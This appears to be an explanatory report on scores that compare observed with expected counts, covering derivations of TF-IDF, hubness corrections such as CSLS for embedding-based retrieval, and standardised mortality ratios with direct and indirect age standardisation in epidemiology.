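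Among 53 words that each occurred between 1,000 and 1,020 times, "governors", "festival" and "gang" appeared in the fewest stories, and "heading", "somewhat" and "noting" in the most. Church and Gale judged by inspection that the words concentrated in fewer stories were better keywords, but did not test them in a search engine. The pattern was fairly stable, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.85 between the 53 words' IDF values in any two years from 1988 to 1992. Church and Gale also conjectured that the best keywords have medium frequencies, where the Poisson prediction fails most, whereas plain IDF favours the rarest words, however they are spread.

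Over the whole range of frequencies, the logarithm of a word's total count closely predicts its IDF. The two had a correlation of −0.994 across 193 words in the same corpus. Church and Gale nonetheless report that attempts to replace IDF with a function of the total count had not been very successful, so the small part of IDF that the total count doesn't predict seems to matter.

### Deriving the weight from relevance

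The best-known derivation of IDF starts from a likelihood ratio. In *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, Robertson (2004) supposes that a relevant document contains a given query word with probability p and an irrelevant one with probability q. The likelihood ratio is then p/q for a document that contains the word and (1 − p)/(1 − q) for one that lacks it. Dividing the first ratio by the second measures how much the word's presence favours relevance compared with its absence. The logarithm of the result, ln[p(1 − q)/((1 − p)q)], is the weight that Robertson and Spärck Jones published in 1976. If words occur independently within the relevant documents and within the irrelevant ones, adding the weights of the query words each document contains ranks documents by their probability of relevance.

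In a search engine, p and q are usually unknown. Croft and Harper suggested in 1979 that p could be the same for every word. Since almost all documents are irrelevant to any one query, q can be estimated from the whole collection as b/d. With p = ½, the weight becomes ln((d − b)/b). For a word in a tenth of the documents, this is ln(9) = 2.20, compared with an IDF of 2.30.

The formula can give common words negative weights. A word in 63 per cent of documents gets a weight of −0.54, so a document would score lower for containing a word that the user typed. Robertson attributes this to holding p constant. If p rises with the word's frequency in the collection, the weight becomes ln(d/b) plus a constant, which restores the original IDF.

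Multiplying by the count is harder to justify. If each repetition of a word were independent of the last, adding the weight once per occurrence would give O × IDF. But b/d is the probability that a document contains the word, while a repetition is an event at one position in the text. Robertson calls this a problem of event spaces, because the two factors of TF-IDF refer to different sets of possible outcomes. Replacing b/d with the word's share of all positions would remove the mismatch, but it would also turn TF-IDF into TF-ICF, which Robertson reports experiments have tended to find less effective.

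The same objection weakens attempts to derive TF-IDF from information theory. Because −ln(b/d) resembles Shannon's measure of the information in a message, several researchers have read IDF as the amount of information a word carries. Robertson replies that every word in a document would then carry information, so a search engine would have no reason to score only the words in the query. The relevance derivation ignores the other words because it assumes they are unrelated to relevance.

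Robertson himself explains the count with a hidden variable, which is whether the document is about the concept that the word stands for. The word's count follows a Poisson distribution, with a higher mean if the document is about the concept. Each further occurrence adds less evidence that it is, because a few occurrences already make the topic nearly certain. The search formula BM25, which Robertson helped to develop, approximates this by multiplying an IDF-like weight by (k + 1)O/(k + O) for a document of average length, where O is the word's count and k is a tuning constant. With k = 1.2, one occurrence counts as 1, ten count as 1.96, and no number of occurrences can count for more than 2.2, whereas in plain TF-IDF the tenth occurrence adds as much as the first.

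Statistical language models give a similar score with an explicit ratio. Sheridan and Onsjö (2020), in *Fisher's exact test explains a popular metric in information retrieval*, review a derivation by Hiemstra, who gave each query word a probability that mixes its rate in the document with its rate in the collection. Dividing by the collection's part of this mixture, which is the same for every document, and taking the logarithm gives each query word a score of ln(1 + c × O/E), where c depends on the mixing proportions. With equal proportions c is 1, and the example word scores ln(11) = 2.40. A query word that the document lacks scores zero. Hiemstra estimated the collection's rates from document counts, so E also comes from those counts.

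### The link to Fisher's exact test

Sheridan and colleagues approach TF-IDF through significance testing. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value, the probability that a word would appear in a document at least as often as it does if the collection's words were distributed among documents at random. If 1,000 words were drawn at random without replacement from a large collection, the chance of getting the example word ten or more times would be about one in nine million. The negative natural logarithm of that p-value is 16.0. Like a word weight, this number is never negative and rises as the word becomes more over-represented.

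The main theorem of Sheridan and colleagues splits this number into parts, one of which is TF-ICF. In the example, TF-ICF contributes 69.1, the document's own-rate term contributes −46.1, and the document's other words contribute 990 × (0.001 − 0.01) = −8.9. A last term, −0.1, accounts for counts above ten. The sum is 14.0, and the smaller terms that the approximation drops make up the remaining 2. The approximation works only if the word is rare in the collection, is much more frequent in the document but still a small part of it, and has a large count. In two numerical checks, the approximation gave 4.7 for an exact value of 5.5 and 23.7 for an exact value of 24.9.

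The step from TF-ICF to TF-IDF in the theorem also requires that all documents have the same length and that the word occur the same number of times in every document that contains it. The own-rate term then turns TF-ICF into TF-IDF because O equals m, as explained earlier. A correction remains, which for the example word is again −9 × 0.99 = −8.9. In one check that met these conditions, the exact value was 46.8, TF-IDF was 63.1, and TF-IDF with the correction was 45.9.

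The correction vanishes only in the extreme case where every document that contains the word consists of nothing else. TF-IDF then approaches the exact value as the collection grows. In a collection of 125 documents of 80 words each, 15 of them made entirely of the word, TF-IDF was 169.6 and the exact value was 172.0.

When these conditions don't hold, the two can differ widely. In one 1,000-word collection, a word occurred 25 times in a 100-word document. Its TF-IDF was 40.2, but the exact value was only 5.5. The word made up 15 per cent of the collection, so its expected count in the document, E, was 15, and a count of 25 was only moderately surprising. IDF was still high because only 4 of the 20 documents contained the word. Sheridan and colleagues call their cleaner results "tenuous bridges" and do not claim that TF-IDF is equivalent to Fisher's test.

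In practice, the test and TF-IDF can agree more closely than the algebra suggests. Sheridan and Onsjö compared them on 10,421 news articles about one criminal case, using a version of TF-IDF that divides the count by the document's length. The results were very similar, especially for picking out the words that best summarise an article.

### A likelihood-ratio test for burstiness

In a later derivation, *Common TF-IDF variants arise as key components in the test statistic*, Ahmed, Sheridan and colleagues (2026) test whether a word is bursty, meaning that its occurrences bunch together in some of the collection's documents. In their reference model, the word has the same rate in every document, so its counts follow binomial distributions. In the alternative, the rate varies between documents according to a beta distribution, so many documents can lack the word while a few contain it many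 times. Many combinations of the alternative's parameters fit almost equally well, so Ahmed and colleagues add a penalty that favours values near the average document length.

The test statistic is twice the penalised log-likelihood of the alternative minus twice the log-likelihood of the reference. The reference gives the TF-ICF term, as in the worked example. The alternative gives a version of TF-IDF that counts a word as 1 if the document contains it at all, and this term is subtracted. Both terms can appear in one formula because the alternative model covers both whether a word occurs in a document and how often. The statistic also has a term that grows with the count and several that depend on the collection, but it has no standard TF-IDF term.

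Ahmed and colleagues provide no way to calculate a p-value, so they use the statistic only as a score. In a simulated collection with a vocabulary of 250 words, the statistic had a correlation of 0.93 with each word's total TF-IDF. They also turned each document's contribution to the statistic into a word weight and used it to classify real texts. On 20 Newsgroups, a set of 18,846 online posts on 20 topics, a classifier's accuracy was 0.80 with the new weight and 0.81 with TF-IDF. On R8, a set of Reuters news stories in eight categories, accuracy was 0.94 with either weight.

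The accuracy on R8 doesn't reflect the poor results on small categories, because about half the stories belong to one category. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines precision, the share of a classifier's positive labels that are right, with recall, the share of a category's members that it finds. For stories about grain, F1 was 0.46 with the new weight and 0.95 with TF-IDF, because the classifier found only 30 per cent of them with the new weight. F1 for shipping stories was 0.50 with the new weight and 0.77 with TF-IDF, and the averages over all eight categories were 0.76 and 0.88. On 20 Newsgroups the new weight did better than TF-IDF in some categories, and it raised F1 from 0.17 to 0.58 in one about Microsoft Windows.

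Similar accuracy is also weak evidence about why TF-IDF works, since two weighting schemes can classify texts equally well for different reasons. The derivation supports only the claim that a likelihood ratio between a bursty model and a non-bursty one produces terms like those in TF-IDF.

### Scores that state their expected count

Other scores for words compare O with E directly. Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that two things occur together and the probability if they were independent. For a word and a document, it is ln(O/E), or 2.30 in the example. Linguists also use it for pairs of words, and a guide by the Austrian research institute OFAI cites a 1989 paper by Church and Hanks for this use. If two words occur 1,000 and 500 times in a million words of text, the second would directly follow the first about 0.5 times by chance. If it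 does so five times, O/E is again 10.

Pointwise mutual information does not account for how much data supports the ratio. *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) proposed likelihood-ratio tests for text instead. The reference hypothesis is that the word has the same rate in two texts, and the alternative is that each text has its own rate. The statistic is twice the logarithm of the generalised likelihood ratio. When the second text is a collection much larger than the document, the statistic is twice the 14.1 calculated above, or 28.1.

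Dunning objected that researchers often assumed normal distributions, which fail for rare events, and much of real text consists of rare words. In the example, the standardised difference (O − E)/√E is 9. A normal distribution gives a difference at least that large a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹, but the exact probability is about 10⁻⁷. Dunning reports that likelihood-ratio tests work well on fairly small samples and nearly match the traditional methods where those are reliable. The tests had already helped to find compound terms and the vocabulary of specialist fields.

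The table compares the scores for three invented examples in a 1,000-word document: the example word; "the", which makes up 5 per cent of the collection; and a rare word that makes up one in 10,000 words of the collection.

| Word | O | E | TF-ICF | ln(O/E) | O ln(O/E) | Dunning's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example word | 10 | 1 | 69.1 | 2.30 | 23.0 | 28.1 |
| "The" | 40 | 50 | 119.8 | −0.22 | −8.9 | 2.3 |
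| Rare word | 1 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 2.30 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

TF-ICF ranks "the" first, although the document uses it less than expected. TF-IDF avoids this if every document contains "the", because IDF is then zero. Pointwise mutual information is unstable when expected counts are small, so it rates one occurrence of the rare word as highly as ten occurrences of the example word. With Dunning's statistic, only the example word passes the 5 per cent cut-off of 3.84. The statistic is also positive for under-used words, so an analyst has to check whether O is above or below E.

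### Is TF-IDF a bias correction?

TF-IDF corrects for one kind of commonness. IDF gives less weight to words that most documents contain, which can change the order of results for a query with several words.

Suppose that documents have equal length and that each query word's count O follows a Poisson distribution, with mean E in ordinary documents and mean m in the documents the user wants. The log-likelihood ratio is then the sum of O ln(m/E) − (m − E) over the query words. The term m − E is the same for every document, so ranking by this ratio gives the same order as TF-IDF. The argument assumes that repetitions of a word are independent, but burstiness makes this false. It also fixes m in advance, but the user may want documents that use the word far more or less often than is typical.

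Unlike a score corrected by its expected value, TF-IDF has no neutral point. If the example word is scattered at random through 1,000-word documents, O − E averages zero, while TF-IDF averages 0.46 and TF-ICF averages 6.9. Neither TF-IDF nor TF-ICF can be negative, so neither can show that a document uses a word less than expected. Plain TF-IDF also ignores document length, so ten occurrences get the same score in 1,000 words as in 10,000.

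Gamst and Wilson (2025), in *Association via Entropy Reduction*, raise a related problem with using TF-IDF to compare two documents: the similarity ranges from 0 to 1, but no value marks the point below which a pair is probably unrelated. Two documents that read "a is the" and "the is a" get the maximum similarity, however common their words are. Gamst and Wilson's alternative measures how much simpler the data become if two documents' shared words have a common source, and zero is its natural cut-off. They tested it on 5.1 million pairs of users of the social network Orkut who had over 100 friends in common. About 8.6 per cent of all the pairs belonged to the same group on the site, compared with about half of the pairs scoring above zero. The new score and TF-IDF performed about equally well with loose cut-offs, but the new score did better among the highest-scoring pairs.

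Describing TF-IDF as a bias correction is therefore a later interpretation. Spärck Jones wanted a weight that distinguished documents from each other, and her 1972 paper contains no expected count. TF-IDF exactly equals O ln(O/E) when a document has the average length and contains the word as often as the average document that contains it. Even then, O ln(O/E) is only part of the log-likelihood ratio. For the example word, that part is 23.0, and the other 990 words reduce the total to 14.1.

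## How do embedding-based search systems subtract an expected similarity?

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network produces for a text, an image or another item, so that items with similar content get similar lists. Many search systems rank items by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between an item's list and the query's, which runs from −1 to 1.

An embedding has no separate entry for each word, so a search system can't give common words less weight the way TF-IDF does. The equivalent of a common word is a hub, an item that lies close to almost every query, so searches return it too often. Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues used CLIP, OpenAI's image-text model, to search 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions (*Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, 2024). CLIP matched one photograph to 162 captions, although only five captions describe each photograph.

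If all embeddings have length one, an item's average similarity to a set of queries equals the dot product of its embedding with the average query embedding. An item whose embedding points towards that average therefore scores fairly well on all of the queries. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) attributes hubs to this effect.

Suppose document A has an average similarity of 0.60 to a set of reference queries, and document B has an average of 0.30. The reference queries are the reference distribution, and each document's average is its expected score. For a new query, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.55, so a plain search ranks A first. Subtracting the averages leaves 0.05 for A and 0.25 for B, which puts B first. Subtracting the same fraction of each average also puts B first if the fraction is above one third, because A leads by 0.10 and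 the averages differ by 0.30.

### CSLS: subtracting the similarity to near neighbours

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, translated words by placing the word embeddings of two languages in one space and looking for the nearest word in the other language. To deal with hubs they introduced cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which has three steps:

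1. For each source word x, average its cosine similarity to its ten nearest words in the target language. Call this r(x).
2. For each target word y, average its cosine similarity to its ten nearest words in the source language. Call this r(y).
3. Score each pair as CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y), and choose the target word with the highest score.

When a system translates one word, r(x) is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect their order. The ranking depends on cos(x, y) − ½r(y), so CSLS in effect subtracts half of each candidate's expected similarity. If the neighbourhood averages of A and B were 0.60 and 0.30, their scores would be 0.35 and 0.40, and B would still come first. The term r(x) matters when a system compares different source words for the same target. Conneau and colleagues made such comparisons when they built a dictionary from pairs of words that were each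 other's nearest neighbours.

Because each word's reference contains only its closest neighbours, most random pairs score below zero. Finding those neighbours for every word takes the most computation. With 200,000 words in each language, comparing all pairs would take 40 billion similarity calculations, so Conneau and colleagues used a fast nearest-neighbour program. Using 5, 10 or 50 neighbours gave essentially the same results, so CSLS needed no tuning.

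They tested CSLS on 1,500 words per language direction, using a mapping between the languages that was learned from 5,000 known translations. In all 12 directions, CSLS raised the share of words whose top candidate was correct. The gains ranged from 2.1 percentage points for English to Chinese to 7.2 for English to Esperanto. When the task was to find the English translation of an Italian sentence among 200,000 candidates, CSLS raised the share of correct top candidates from 53.5 to 69.5 per cent. An earlier correction, the inverted softmax, did better than CSLS in three directions, all into English, but for English to Chinese it scored 35.7 per cent, below the 40.6 per cent of plain cosine similarity.

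### Distribution normalisation: subtracting the average embedding

Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*, proposed a cheaper correction for models like CLIP. The user takes about 100 unlabelled images and texts, averages their embeddings to get a mean image μ and a mean text ν, and subtracts half of each mean from every embedding of its kind. For an image x and a text y, the score is

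(x − ½μ) · (y − ½ν) = x·y − ½ x·ν − ½ μ·y + ¼ μ·ν.

The term x·ν is the image's average similarity to the reference texts, and μ·y is the text's average similarity to the reference images. For a text query, only x·y and x·ν vary between images, so this method also subtracts half of each image's expected similarity. It averages over all the reference items, while CSLS averages over only the nearest ones. It adds almost no running time, and ten reference samples worked nearly as well as 100.

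Zhou and colleagues measured recall at 1, the share of queries whose top result is correct, on COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. They tested three models on each collection, searching for images by caption and for captions by image. The correction raised recall in 11 of the 12 cases, by 0.5 to 4.6 points. Recall fell from 52.4 to 51.7 per cent when CLIP searched for captions of COCO images. The correction also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming car models from 58.6 to 57.5 per cent. A milder version, which averages the corrected score with the plain one, removed both losses but gave smaller gains in most other cases.

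Chowdhury and colleagues later found that distribution normalisation lowered recall in 14 of 28 combinations of model and benchmark when captions were the queries. All 14 losses involved models fine-tuned (trained further) on one of the two benchmarks. The four models that weren't fine-tuned this way gained on both, though three of them gained less than one point. Zhou and colleagues had found that the milder version improved a fine-tuned CLIP on COCO by an average of 0.8 points, so the two tests gave different results for fine-tuned models.

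### Nearest neighbour normalisation: a stored offset for each item

Chowdhury and colleagues proposed nearest neighbour normalisation, which combines a bank of reference queries with CSLS's focus on near neighbours. For each candidate r, the system finds the k reference queries most similar to it and averages their similarities. It multiplies the average by a constant α and subtracts the result from r's similarity to every new query:

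corrected score = s(q, r) − α × (average similarity of r to its k nearest reference queries).

Chowdhury and colleagues chose α and k on held-out data. When captions were the queries, the best α was between 0.25 and 0.75 for every model, so the best correction subtracted only part of the neighbourhood average.

The offset doesn't depend on the new query, so a system can calculate it once per item and store it as an extra entry in the item's embedding. If each query embedding gets a matching entry of −1, an ordinary dot product subtracts the offset. Calculating the offsets for CLIP on COCO took 22.7 seconds by comparing every pair and 0.4 seconds with an approximate search index, which lowered recall by only 0.09 points.

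With training captions from the same benchmark as references, recall at 1 rose in 26 of the 28 combinations. CLIP gained the most, rising from 30.4 to 37.5 per cent on COCO, and its worst hub shrank from 162 captions to 48. In the other two combinations recall fell by at most 0.2 points, both times for models fine-tuned on Flickr30k and tested on it. When images were the queries, the largest fall was 0.7 points. The match between the references and the queries also mattered. With Flickr30k captions as references, CLIP gained 3.0 points on COCO instead of 7.1.

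The correction can also reduce social bias if a model scores some groups' images too highly for every query. Chowdhury and colleagues searched photographs of people at work with captions that didn't mention gender. With the correction, the share of men minus the share of women in the top six results fell from 0.35 to 0.07 on average, and the share of top results showing the right occupation rose from 56.5 to 69.6 per cent.

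### Why subtract instead of dividing?

Dividing by an expected cosine similarity is unstable because the expected value can be zero or negative. Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues (2026) found in *MINER* that SigLIP 2, an image-text model from Google, gave cluttered photographs an average similarity of only 0.139 to their own captions. The model's average similarities between photographs and unrelated captions can therefore be close to zero. Suppose two photographs both have a similarity of 0.10 to a query, and their expected similarities are 0.01 and −0.01. Subtracting the expected similarities gives 0.09 and 0.11, but dividing by them gives 10 and −10.

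Subtraction also fits the way developers train these models. In contrastive training, the model learns to pick out each image's caption from a batch of matching pairs. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) showed that the best score for this task is proportional to a likelihood ratio, which here is a caption's probability given the image divided by its probability overall. Suppose one caption is ten times as probable given the image as it is overall, and another is equally probable either way. If one of the two belongs to the image, the probability that it is the first is 10/(10 + 1), or 91 per cent.

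CLIP multiplies the cosine similarity by a scaling factor a, which is close to 100, and uses the exponential of the result as its score. The scaled cosine therefore estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) likewise states that the best similarity equals the pointwise mutual information, the ln(O/E) used to score words, plus a constant. Because a is close to 100, subtracting 0.01 from a cosine divides the estimated ratio by about e, or 2.7.

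But if the scaled cosine is already a log ratio, it isn't obvious why it needs another correction. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, write the relation for an image i and a text t with similarity s as

p(t | i) / p(t) = exp(a × s) / Z(i),

where Z(i) is the average of exp(a × s) over all texts. A matching equation for p(i | t) / p(i) has Z(t), an average over all images, in the denominator. The two ratios on the left are equal by definition, so both equations can hold only if Z is the same for every image and every text. An image with an unusually large Z(i) is a hub. In a perfectly trained model there would be none, at least on data like the training data. Real hubs show that training was imperfect or that the search covers different material, and dividing by Z(i) removes the excess. On the cosine scale, this means subtracting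 ln Z(i)/a.

This quantity is an expected similarity that gives near queries far more weight than distant ones. With a = 100, a query with a similarity of 0.30 gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.20. This may be why averaging over the nearest queries tends to work better than averaging over all of them.

Querybank normalisation makes this kind of correction directly by dividing exp(β × s) by its sum over the reference queries. It requires computing every candidate's similarity to every reference query and tuning β. Alquwayfili and colleagues found that the default β of 20 cut CLIP's recall on COCO from 36.3 to 13.1 per cent, while the best value, 2, raised it to 38.2 per cent. Chowdhury and colleagues found that values of 25 to 200 worked well for a closely related method, which raised CLIP's recall on COCO by 7.4 points. The drop at 20 may therefore be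 due more to implementation details than to the form of the correction.

### Does the gain persist in newer models?

CSLS still improves retrieval in newer models, but by less. Alquwayfili and colleagues applied it to CLIP and two later models without any other change. The table shows recall at 1, in per cent, with captions as queries.

| Model | COCO, plain | COCO, CSLS | Flickr30k, plain | Flickr30k, CSLS |
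|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 36.32 | 42.67 | 64.48 | 72.30 |
| SigLIP | 54.24 | 57.55 | 82.94 | 86.32 |
| SigLIP 2 | 56.55 | 59.44 | 83.72 | 86.36 |

SigLIP 2 gained less than half as much as CLIP on COCO, and about a third as much on Flickr30k. The reference in this test was the test captions themselves, which a live search system wouldn't have in advance. Replacing them with a separate set of captions changed recall by at most 0.9 points across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and raised it in seven.

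CSLS and nearest neighbour normalisation performed almost equally well on SigLIP 2. Alquwayfili and colleagues compared them on two sets of cluttered photographs whose captions each name one small object, in a system that also searched cropped parts of the images. On the first set, recall was 48.7 per cent without a correction, 51.5 with CSLS and 51.4 with nearest neighbour normalisation. On the second, the corresponding figures were 49.0, 51.8 and 52.1.

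The size of the collection made a larger difference. When Alquwayfili and colleagues kept the first set's queries but added other photographs to the collection, SigLIP 2's gain from CSLS fell from 3.21 points with 3,248 photographs to 0.67 with 7,862 and −0.03 with 11,232. CLIP still gained 4.0 points with 8,862 photographs. Part of the decline may come from the reference queries, which described only the original photographs. The added photographs would therefore have low expected similarities, and the correction would subtract little from them. Many real collections are far larger than 11,232 items, so gains on small benchmarks may overstate the benefit for a strong model.

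There is less evidence outside image search. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that CSLS also improved word matching with embeddings from recent language models. For text search, *HypRAG* (2026) measured how often each of 100,000 passages appeared in the top ten results for 6,980 queries. With one method of combining word embeddings into a passage embedding, 97.45 per cent of the passages never appeared. Even a perfectly balanced search would leave out about 30 per cent, because the top-ten lists contain only 69,800 places in total. *HypRAG* shows that hubness occurs in text search, but it reduced hubness by changing the geometry of the embeddings, so it does not show that subtraction would work there.

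Some systems gain little or nothing from the correction. Chowdhury and colleagues tested theirs on a version of the BLIP model that processes each image and text together instead of comparing separate embeddings, and recall rose only from 66.16 to 66.24 per cent. *ADELT* (2023), a system for translating code between machine-learning libraries, tested CSLS for matching the libraries' keywords but did not adopt it. *NeighborRetr* (2025) trains a video search model to avoid hubs, and adding querybank normalisation afterwards lowered its summed recall by 2.5 per cent.

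The benchmarks also favour the correction because every COCO photograph is the right answer to the same number of captions. In other tasks, some items are the right answer more often than others. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) points out that researchers have paid little attention to whether hubs are always a nuisance. It studies the word pieces that language models predict next, where the hubs are frequent ones that fit the context. Subtracting the expected similarity there would penalise common predictions even though they are often correct.

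## How do epidemiologists compare observed with expected deaths?

Death rates rise steeply with age, so epidemiologists calculate expected deaths separately for each age group. A crude death rate, which divides all deaths by all people, ignores age and can hide large differences. ScotPHO, Scotland's public health observatory, gives the example of 1901 and 1981. The crude death rates were similar, but mortality was higher in every age band in 1901. The 1981 population was much older, which offset its lower mortality at each age.

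The SMR deals with this through indirect standardisation. The analyst applies the death rates of a standard population, such as the whole country, to the people in the place under study.

### Calculating an SMR

Suppose that the standard death rates are 1 per 1,000 a year for young people and 10 per 1,000 for old people. Town A has 9,000 young and 1,000 old residents, and 37 of them died last year. The calculation has three steps:

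1. Multiply the number of residents in each age group by the standard rate for that group. This gives 9 expected deaths among the young and 10 among the old.
2. Add the results, so E = 19.
3. Divide the observed deaths by E. The SMR is 37/19 = 1.95.

Town A had 95 per cent more deaths than its residents would have had at the standard rates. A real calculation would use more age groups, and usually separate rates for men and women, but the steps are the same.

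The analyst needs the ages of the living residents but not of the 37 who died. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, describe a case from 1905 where this was decisive. Statisticians wanted to study England's falling birth rate, but English birth records left out the mother's age. They therefore multiplied the number of English women of each age by the Swedish birth rate for that age, added up the results, and compared the sum with the actual number of births.

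A confidence interval shows how much of the 95 per cent excess could be due to chance. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the lower 95 per cent limit is 26.05, the average at which 37 or more deaths would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper limit is 51.00, the average at which 37 or fewer would occur 2.5 per cent of the time. Dividing both by 19 gives an interval for the SMR of 1.37 to 2.68. A simpler method uses √O divided by E as the standard error, here 0.32, and gives 1.32 to 2.57. Both methods treat E as exact, which is reasonable if the standard rates come from a large population.

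### From annuity societies to official statistics

*The Method of Expected Number of Deaths, 1786-1886-1986* (Keiding, 1987) traces the calculation to William Dale, a former house steward. In 1777 Dale wanted to prove that a London annuity society had promised its members more than it could pay. Using death rates from the city of Breslau, he calculated that 163 members should have died over seven years. Only 93 had died, a ratio of 0.57, so the society would have to support many more survivors than the Breslau rates implied. Dale dropped the decimals from the expected numbers instead of rounding them, which made E smaller and his argument more cautious.

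Later writers seem to have forgotten this work, and the actuary F. G. P. Neison reinvented the method in January 1844. The reformer Edwin Chadwick had proposed comparing districts by average age at death. Neison replied that no two districts have the same age structure. The average age at death was 23.2 years in Sheffield and 29.1 in London, but Neison calculated that Sheffield's would have been 28.1 with London's age structure. Most of the gap was therefore due to Sheffield's younger population. Neison also suggested the reverse calculation, indirect standardisation, which applies one set of death rates to different populations.

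William Farr, who worked in the office of England's Registrar-General, made expected deaths a routine part of official statistics. He used the death rates of the "healthy districts", where no more than 17 people per 1,000 died each year, as his standard. London averaged 57,582 deaths a year from 1849 to 1853, compared with 36,179 expected at those rates. Farr reported the difference, 21,403, as "unnatural deaths", while the ratio of the two figures, the SMR, is 1.59.

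The Danish statistician Harald Westergaard showed in 1882 that adjusting for age alone can give the wrong answer. There were 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870, compared with 301 expected from national death rates by age. The resulting SMR of 1.13 suggests that doctors were unhealthy. But doctors spent about 80 per cent of their years at risk in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where mortality was higher than in the countryside. When Westergaard used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the rural districts, the expected number rose to 392 and the SMR fell to 0.87. He advised subdividing the data until further divisions no longer changed the result.

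### Why two SMRs may not be comparable

Town B has the same number of residents as Town A, but 1,000 are young and 9,000 are old. In both towns, 3 per 1,000 young people and 10 per 1,000 old people die each year.

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Young residents | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Old residents | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Observed deaths (O) | 27 + 10 = 37 | 3 + 90 = 93 |
| Expected deaths (E) | 9 + 10 = 19 | 1 + 90 = 91 |
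| SMR | 1.95 | 1.02 |

The risk of death for young people is the same in both towns, as is the risk for old people. Yet Town A appears to have almost twice the standard mortality, while Town B appears normal. The confidence intervals don't reveal the problem. Town B's interval, 0.82 to 1.25, doesn't overlap with Town A's, so a reader could easily conclude that living in Town A is more dangerous.

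Each SMR is correct for its own town. In both towns, young people die at three times the standard rate and old people at the standard rate. In Town A, young people account for 9 of the 19 expected deaths, so the tripled rate has a large effect on the total. In Town B, they account for 1 of the 91 expected deaths, so it has almost no effect.

SMRs can rank two places in the wrong order. Suppose Town B's rates rise to 4 and 11 per 1,000, so people of every age are more likely to die there than in Town A. Town B would have 4 + 99 = 103 deaths and an SMR of 1.13, still far below Town A's 1.95.

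Official reports gave a mortality index for each of many occupations or districts, and readers naturally compared the indices with one another. The British statistician Udny Yule therefore argued in 1934 that dividing one index by another should give a legitimate comparison of the two groups' mortality. The SMR fails this test, and Yule called indirect standardisation "hardly a method of standardisation at all".

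### When the age mix doesn't matter

The SMR is an average of the rate ratios at each age. Let nᵢ be the number of residents in age group i, sᵢ the standard death rate, and rᵢ the town's death rate divided by the standard rate. The group has nᵢsᵢ expected deaths and nᵢsᵢrᵢ observed deaths. Adding over the age groups gives

SMR = Σ nᵢsᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢsᵢ.

The SMR is the average of the age groups' rate ratios, weighted by expected deaths. For Town A, this is (9 × 3 + 10 × 1)/19 = 1.95. If the rate ratio is the same at every age, the SMR equals that ratio, whatever the age mix. If the ratio differs between two age groups, the SMR depends on the age mix, because a town with residents only in the first group has a different SMR from a town with residents only in the second. Percy Stokes, who discussed Yule's paper when it appeared, said that teachers of the method already told students this.

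Excess deaths per person follow a different rule. Let tᵢ be the town's death rate at age i and N its total population. Then

(O − E)/N = Σ (nᵢ/N)(tᵢ − sᵢ).

This is an average of the rate differences, weighted by each age group's share of the living population. By the same argument, it is independent of the age mix only if the difference between the town's rate and the standard rate is the same at every age.

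The table applies three sets of death rates to both towns. The standard rates are still 1 and 10 per 1,000.

| Rates in both towns, per 1,000 (young, old) | SMR, Town A | SMR, Town B | Excess per 1,000, Town A | Excess per 1,000, Town B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | 1.95 | 1.02 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 30 (three times the standard) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| 3 and 12 (two more than the standard) | 2.05 | 1.22 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

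With the first set of rates, neither measure has the same value in the towns. With the second set only the SMR does, and with the third only the excess per person does. Both measures can be independent of the age mix only if the standard rate is the same at every age or the town's rates equal the standard ones. Because mortality rises so much with age, an analyst who finds a real difference in mortality can expect at least one measure to depend on the age mix.

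### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation avoids the problem by reversing the calculation and applying each town's own death rates to one standard population. If half of the standard population is young and half is old, both towns get a standardised rate of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5 per 1,000. The standard death rates give 5.5 per 1,000 for the same population, and the ratio, 6.5/5.5 = 1.18, is the comparative mortality figure (CMF). The CMF is also an average of the rate ratios, but its weights come from the standard population and are the same for every town. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that analysts can compare directly standardised rates by ratio or difference if the rates use the same standard population.

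Keiding and Clayton explain that the SMR describes the study population by comparing its deaths with the number expected at the standard rates. The CMF instead describes the standard population, by comparing the deaths it would have at the study population's rates with its actual deaths. If the two populations swap roles, the new CMF is one divided by the original SMR.

Direct standardisation still depends on the choice of standard population. If that population is 80 per cent young and 20 per cent old, the standardised rate for Towns A and B is 4.4 per 1,000 and the CMF is 1.57 instead of 1.18. The choice can also change a ranking. Suppose a third town has death rates of 2 per 1,000 for the young and 12 for the old. Its standardised rate is higher than that of Towns A and B with the half-and-half population (7.0 against 6.5) but lower with the younger population (4.0 against 4.4). The third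 town is safer for the young and more dangerous for the old, so no summary can settle which town is healthier. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa wrote in 1964 that no single summary could replace a detailed comparison of the rates at each age.

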